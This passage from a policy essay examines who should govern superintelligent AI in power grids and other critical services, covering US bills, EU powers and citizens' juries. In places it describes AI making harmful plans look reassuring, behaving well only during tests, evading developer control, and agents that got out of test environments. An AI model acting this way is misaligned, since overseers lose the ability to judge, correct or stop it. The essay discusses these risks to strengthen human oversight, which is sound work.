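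For electricity, the closest existing rules are the American grid standards on backup control centres. Companies that run the high-voltage network must be able to replace the functions of a lost control centre, normally within two hours, and must test the backup for at least two hours every year. The main centre and the backup must not depend on each other. The standard was written with fires and storms in mind and does not address what happens if both centres rent the same AI model. Neither centre would then depend on the other, but both would depend on the model's supplier. Even if each centre used a different AI, the company could pass the test without having anyone who could run the grid by hand.

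None of these rules clearly requires a utility to show that people can keep the power on with every AI switched off. A regulator could require this with a short rule that makes each utility run without AI for one day a year and publish the share of normal service its staff maintained. A fall from 90% to 60% over five years, for example, would reveal growing dependence on AI while there was still time to train more operators.

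### Oversight by people who cannot judge the AI

Rules that require human approval depend on the human being able to tell a good plan from a bad one. In a made-up example, an AI agent at a substation proposes 10,000 switching plans, 100 of them harmful. A skilled operator blocks 80% of the harmful plans and mistakenly blocks 5% of the good ones. A second operator can't tell them apart and blocks 5% of all plans on instinct. The skilled operator approves 20 harmful plans, while the second approves about 95.

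| | Harmful plans blocked | Good plans blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled operator | 80 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 |
| Operator who cannot judge the plans | 5 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 |

Both operators interfere about equally often, and both would satisfy a rule that only required a human to approve each plan. But the second causes as much delay as the first and lets through almost all the harm. With a misaligned superintelligent AI, the result could be even worse, because the AI could make harmful plans look especially reassuring.

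A regulator could tell the two operators apart by planting known errors, as Utah could with its prescription reviewers. This test would work well for present AI but would give false reassurance about a superintelligent AI, because it could include only the kinds of harm that people already understand.

Limiting the agent's access and using independent devices to stop it would still work if nobody could judge its plans. But the utility would also need a fallback, or stopping the agent might do more harm than letting it continue.

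It is unclear whether such safeguards would satisfy European law. The AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them, understand their abilities and limits, and interpret their output. On a strict reading, no company could lawfully let a superintelligent AI control a substation if nobody could follow its decisions. On a looser reading, the words "as appropriate and proportionate" would let the developer rely on a stop button, even if its operator had no way of knowing when to press it. Courts have not had to choose between these readings, because the duties do not yet apply.

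## Who should decide about superintelligent AI

A country could come to depend on a superintelligent AI without anyone having decided that it should. Suppose a hospital rents the AI because it diagnoses well, a grid company because it cuts costs, and a telephone company because its competitors already have it. Each purchase is reasonable, but each buyer thinks only about its own service. A medical regulator may examine the hospital's AI and a utility commission the grid company's, but neither counts how many critical services rent the same AI. Only the company that sells it knows the total, and that company has a commercial interest in increasing it.

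The European Union has started tracking which technology suppliers its financial sector depends on. Banks and insurers must report their suppliers, and in November 2025 financial supervisors named 19 suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as critical to the whole sector. The supervisors now oversee these 19 directly. No comparable body seems to track AI suppliers across electricity, medicine and communications.

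Before a superintelligent AI could run a power grid, a developer would have to build it and release it to customers, and a grid company would have to install it. Different people have power over each of these decisions.

### Who could decide

| Candidate | Claim to decide | What they know best | What could bias them | Power today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | They make the AI | Its abilities and test results | Sales and fear of rivals | Can refuse to build, release or sell it |
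| Infrastructure operators | They answer for the service | Their equipment and staff | Lower costs | Choose what to install and how much authority it gets |
| Sector regulators | The law makes them responsible for safety | Past failures in their sector | Closeness to the industry | Licences, standards and fines in one sector |
| Legislatures | Voters elect them | What voters will accept | Donors and the next election | Can ban, license or fund, but slowly |
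| International bodies | Harm can cross borders | How countries compare | Rivalry between members | Mostly declarations |
| Workers | They would have to run the fallback | What goes wrong on an ordinary shift | Keeping their jobs | Bargaining and strikes |
| The public | They bear the harm | What they could live without | Cheap service now | Votes, and now and then a citizens' jury |

Neither AI developers nor grid operators know enough to decide alone. A developer can test whether its AI cheats but doesn't know whether the night shift could still balance the grid by hand. The shift supervisor knows that but can't judge the AI. A legislature could require both to share what they know with a regulator.

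Workers can have more influence than debates about AI policy suggest. Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days in October 2024, partly over automation, and their next contract kept fully automated equipment out of the ports. The union was protecting jobs, and critics say such rules make American ports slower. But a port that still employs crane operators has people who can unload a ship when the software fails.

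### Three proposals in Congress

The US Congress has not passed a law on frontier models. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September 2026 but none had reached the House floor. Some states have passed their own laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

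*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main federal proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan has revised since July, is the least prescriptive bill and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Both bills rely on independent organisations for checks.

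Under the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before their release or internal use. The government could also limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. Most of this would start only after 18 months, though an emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately. In the past 18 months, frontier models have gone from handling tasks of an hour or two to tasks of a day or more, so the delayed rules might first apply to a very different kind of AI.

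President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight, but his administration's Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence leads the force.

### The proposed ban

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligent AI. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, after which advanced systems would need approval before deployment. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill and that it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats take over Congress in January, but Trump can still veto the bill.

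*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence to include any AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. This definition is a problem because today's frontier models already match people at a great many tasks, so a court might find that the ban covers them. Supporters may welcome that, but people who want to ban only superintelligent AI would be voting for much more than they intended.

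An open statement from October 2025, organised by the Future of Life Institute, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement does not define consensus. If nine in ten researchers thought a design was safe and the rest put the chance of catastrophe at one in three, governments would disagree about whether that was consensus.

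### Which proposals reach the control room

In most of these proposals, "deployment" means that a developer releases a model or starts using it. Few of them address the separate decision a grid company makes when it connects the model to its circuit breakers.

| | Building | Release | Installation in a critical service |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The July version allowed the government to suspend development | Government could block a dangerous model | The July version mostly left this to the states |
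| MONITOR Act | Apparently needs no licence | Needs approval | No separate approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Possible limits on the growth of abilities | Government tests, and could block release | No separate approval, but developers would be liable for some harm |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Statement of October 2025 | Prohibited until both conditions hold | Follows from the first column | Follows from the first column |
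| EU powers over general-purpose models | Developers of the most capable models must assess serious risks | Commission can restrict sale | Separate rules from December 2027 |

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports FRONTIER, calls the July version's division of labour a strength. The division makes some sense, since a federal office that tests models could not also inspect thousands of control rooms. But a model that passed the federal tests in 2028 could be running substations in 2030, and a state utility commission would have to think to ask about it.

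The power to stop a model also becomes harder to use as more services depend on the model. Suppose 300 hospitals and 40 utilities rent the same one. An emergency order would affect all of them at once, and the commerce secretary would face the same choice between two harms as the grid engineers, but on a national scale. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) covers a separate House bill that would give the Department of Homeland Security similar authority. An official with either power would need an up-to-date list of the services that use the model and how long each could manage without it. As publicly described, these proposals do not clearly provide for such a list.

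### What companies have held back

Some developers have held back models without a law requiring it. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic has also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Reuters reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model fell short in alignment tests.

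These decisions probably cost both companies money, but they may not delay dangerous AI by much. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its competitors' work continue. Withholding a model from customers keeps it out of hospitals and power grids, but the company can still use it to write code and do research. The SAFE AI draft covers internal use for this reason.

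Companies also restrict what customers may do with their models. OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025 forbids customers to automate high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure, without human review. This is one of the few existing rules that directly address putting AI in charge of such systems. Customers can easily break it, because OpenAI sees the text that goes into its model but may not know that the model is controlling a circuit breaker. The policy's "human review" could also mean ten seconds per decision, and OpenAI can change the policy at any time.

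### Reasons for and against leaving it to them

Developers know their models better than any outsider and can act within a day. Amodei did not need a vote in Congress to postpone a training run. A regulator that had to prove a danger first might have taken months and focused on the wrong one.

A company that holds back loses business to one that does not, so its restraint is likely to weaken when it matters most. The companies seem to know this. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement in July asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff argues that Congress failed when it left social media companies to regulate themselves.

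Anthropic's own draft bill gives critics a more specific reason for doubt. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and the risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. These conditions would not cover an AI that might black out a region through misjudgement, however many people could die, or one that was dangerous because too many hospitals depended on it.

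Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic's draft AI safety bill could make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company called its proposals sensible, then said it would revise the draft. Anthropic's concern about safety could still be sincere, since a company can want regulation and still write it in a way that suits its business.

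Employees who disagree with their company have limited protection. OpenAI fired three people in October, and one of them said they had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. That is one side's account, but it may discourage other employees from speaking up.

### Ban, license, regulate by sector or race

People who want a ban or a pause usually think nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligent AI, so rules about who may install it would come too late. Their opponents reply that a ban would also delay cures and safer hospitals, and that it would be hard to enforce as building such an AI became cheaper.

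Licensing is a compromise already used for aircraft and medicines. In a critique of a framework proposed by OpenAI, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that a federal approval requirement is effective only to the extent that the testing agency has the staff and tools to keep up with new models. It also notes that with roughly five frontier developers, the government could do the testing itself, perhaps faster and more independently than private assessors. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, a spokesman for NetChoice, which represents technology companies, says that audits and data sharing could expose trade secrets. More seriously, a licence would give people false confidence in an AI that behaved well only during tests.

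Sector-by-sector regulation leaves the decision to people who know the consequences of a missed sepsis case or a wrongly opened breaker. It suits narrow AI very well, and people who expect AI to change society slowly tend to prefer it. Its weakness is that no regulator is responsible if the same model fails in two sectors at once. A small office that only tracked shared suppliers and tested fallbacks across sectors would remove much of that weakness at little cost.

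Others oppose restraint because rivals may not practise it. If the United States paused for two years and China did not, the first superintelligent AI might belong to a government that Americans trust even less than their own companies. This is a serious argument against a long pause by one country, but a weaker one against a short pause, since a country that leads by six months can spend six weeks on safety and still be ahead.

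The argument is even weaker for infrastructure, except in the case of armed forces. A country that builds a superintelligent AI but keeps it out of its power grid gives up some cheap electricity, but its researchers can continue their work. It also denies its rivals a target, because disabling a widely used AI could disable every service that relied on it.

### Agreements between countries

The case for international decisions is strongest for building superintelligent AI, because building it in one country could endanger all the others. Existing agreements don't provide for such decisions. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next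 Web. The United States and China did not sign.

Britain wants a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 G20 presidency. Prime Minister Andy Burnham's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, lists human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Human oversight could cover critical infrastructure, but only if negotiators specify whether a human veto is enough.

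The European Commission has firmer powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their developers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that it planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over the agents that got out of test environments. Some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission could keep a dangerous model off the European market but would have little power over it while the developer was still building and testing it, even in Europe.

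Without agreement, countries might try to stop each other by force. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect governments to sabotage a rival that seems close to dominating the world with AI. The sabotage they describe includes cyberattacks on the power plants that supply the rival's data centres. A race to build superintelligent AI could therefore damage critical infrastructure before any such AI was running it.

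Countries don't need a treaty to decide who controls their own grids. A government that can't stop a foreign company from building a superintelligent AI can still ban its utilities from installing it, or allow it only where staff have shown that they can work without it.

### What citizens say when they have time

In a citizens' jury, a small, varied group hears from experts and discusses a question before answering it. Van der Veer and colleagues (2021) reported on two British juries of 18 people each that met in 2019. The jurors had to choose between a very accurate AI that could not explain its decisions and a less accurate one that could.

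The jurors favoured accuracy over explanations for diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys to patients, but thought explanations mattered at least as much for hiring and criminal justice. Balancing a power grid probably resembles the medical cases more, so an informed public might accept an AI whose decisions nobody could follow, provided it worked well. That preference is reasonable for narrow AI with a long record, but it would be riskier for superintelligent AI, because a misaligned one could also work well for years.

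Thirty-six people are too few to represent a country, and they were not considering an AI that might be impossible to switch off. A new jury could consider that possibility directly. Its members could visit a control room, watch the staff try to run it without AI, and then say how much more they would pay each month to keep the staff in practice.
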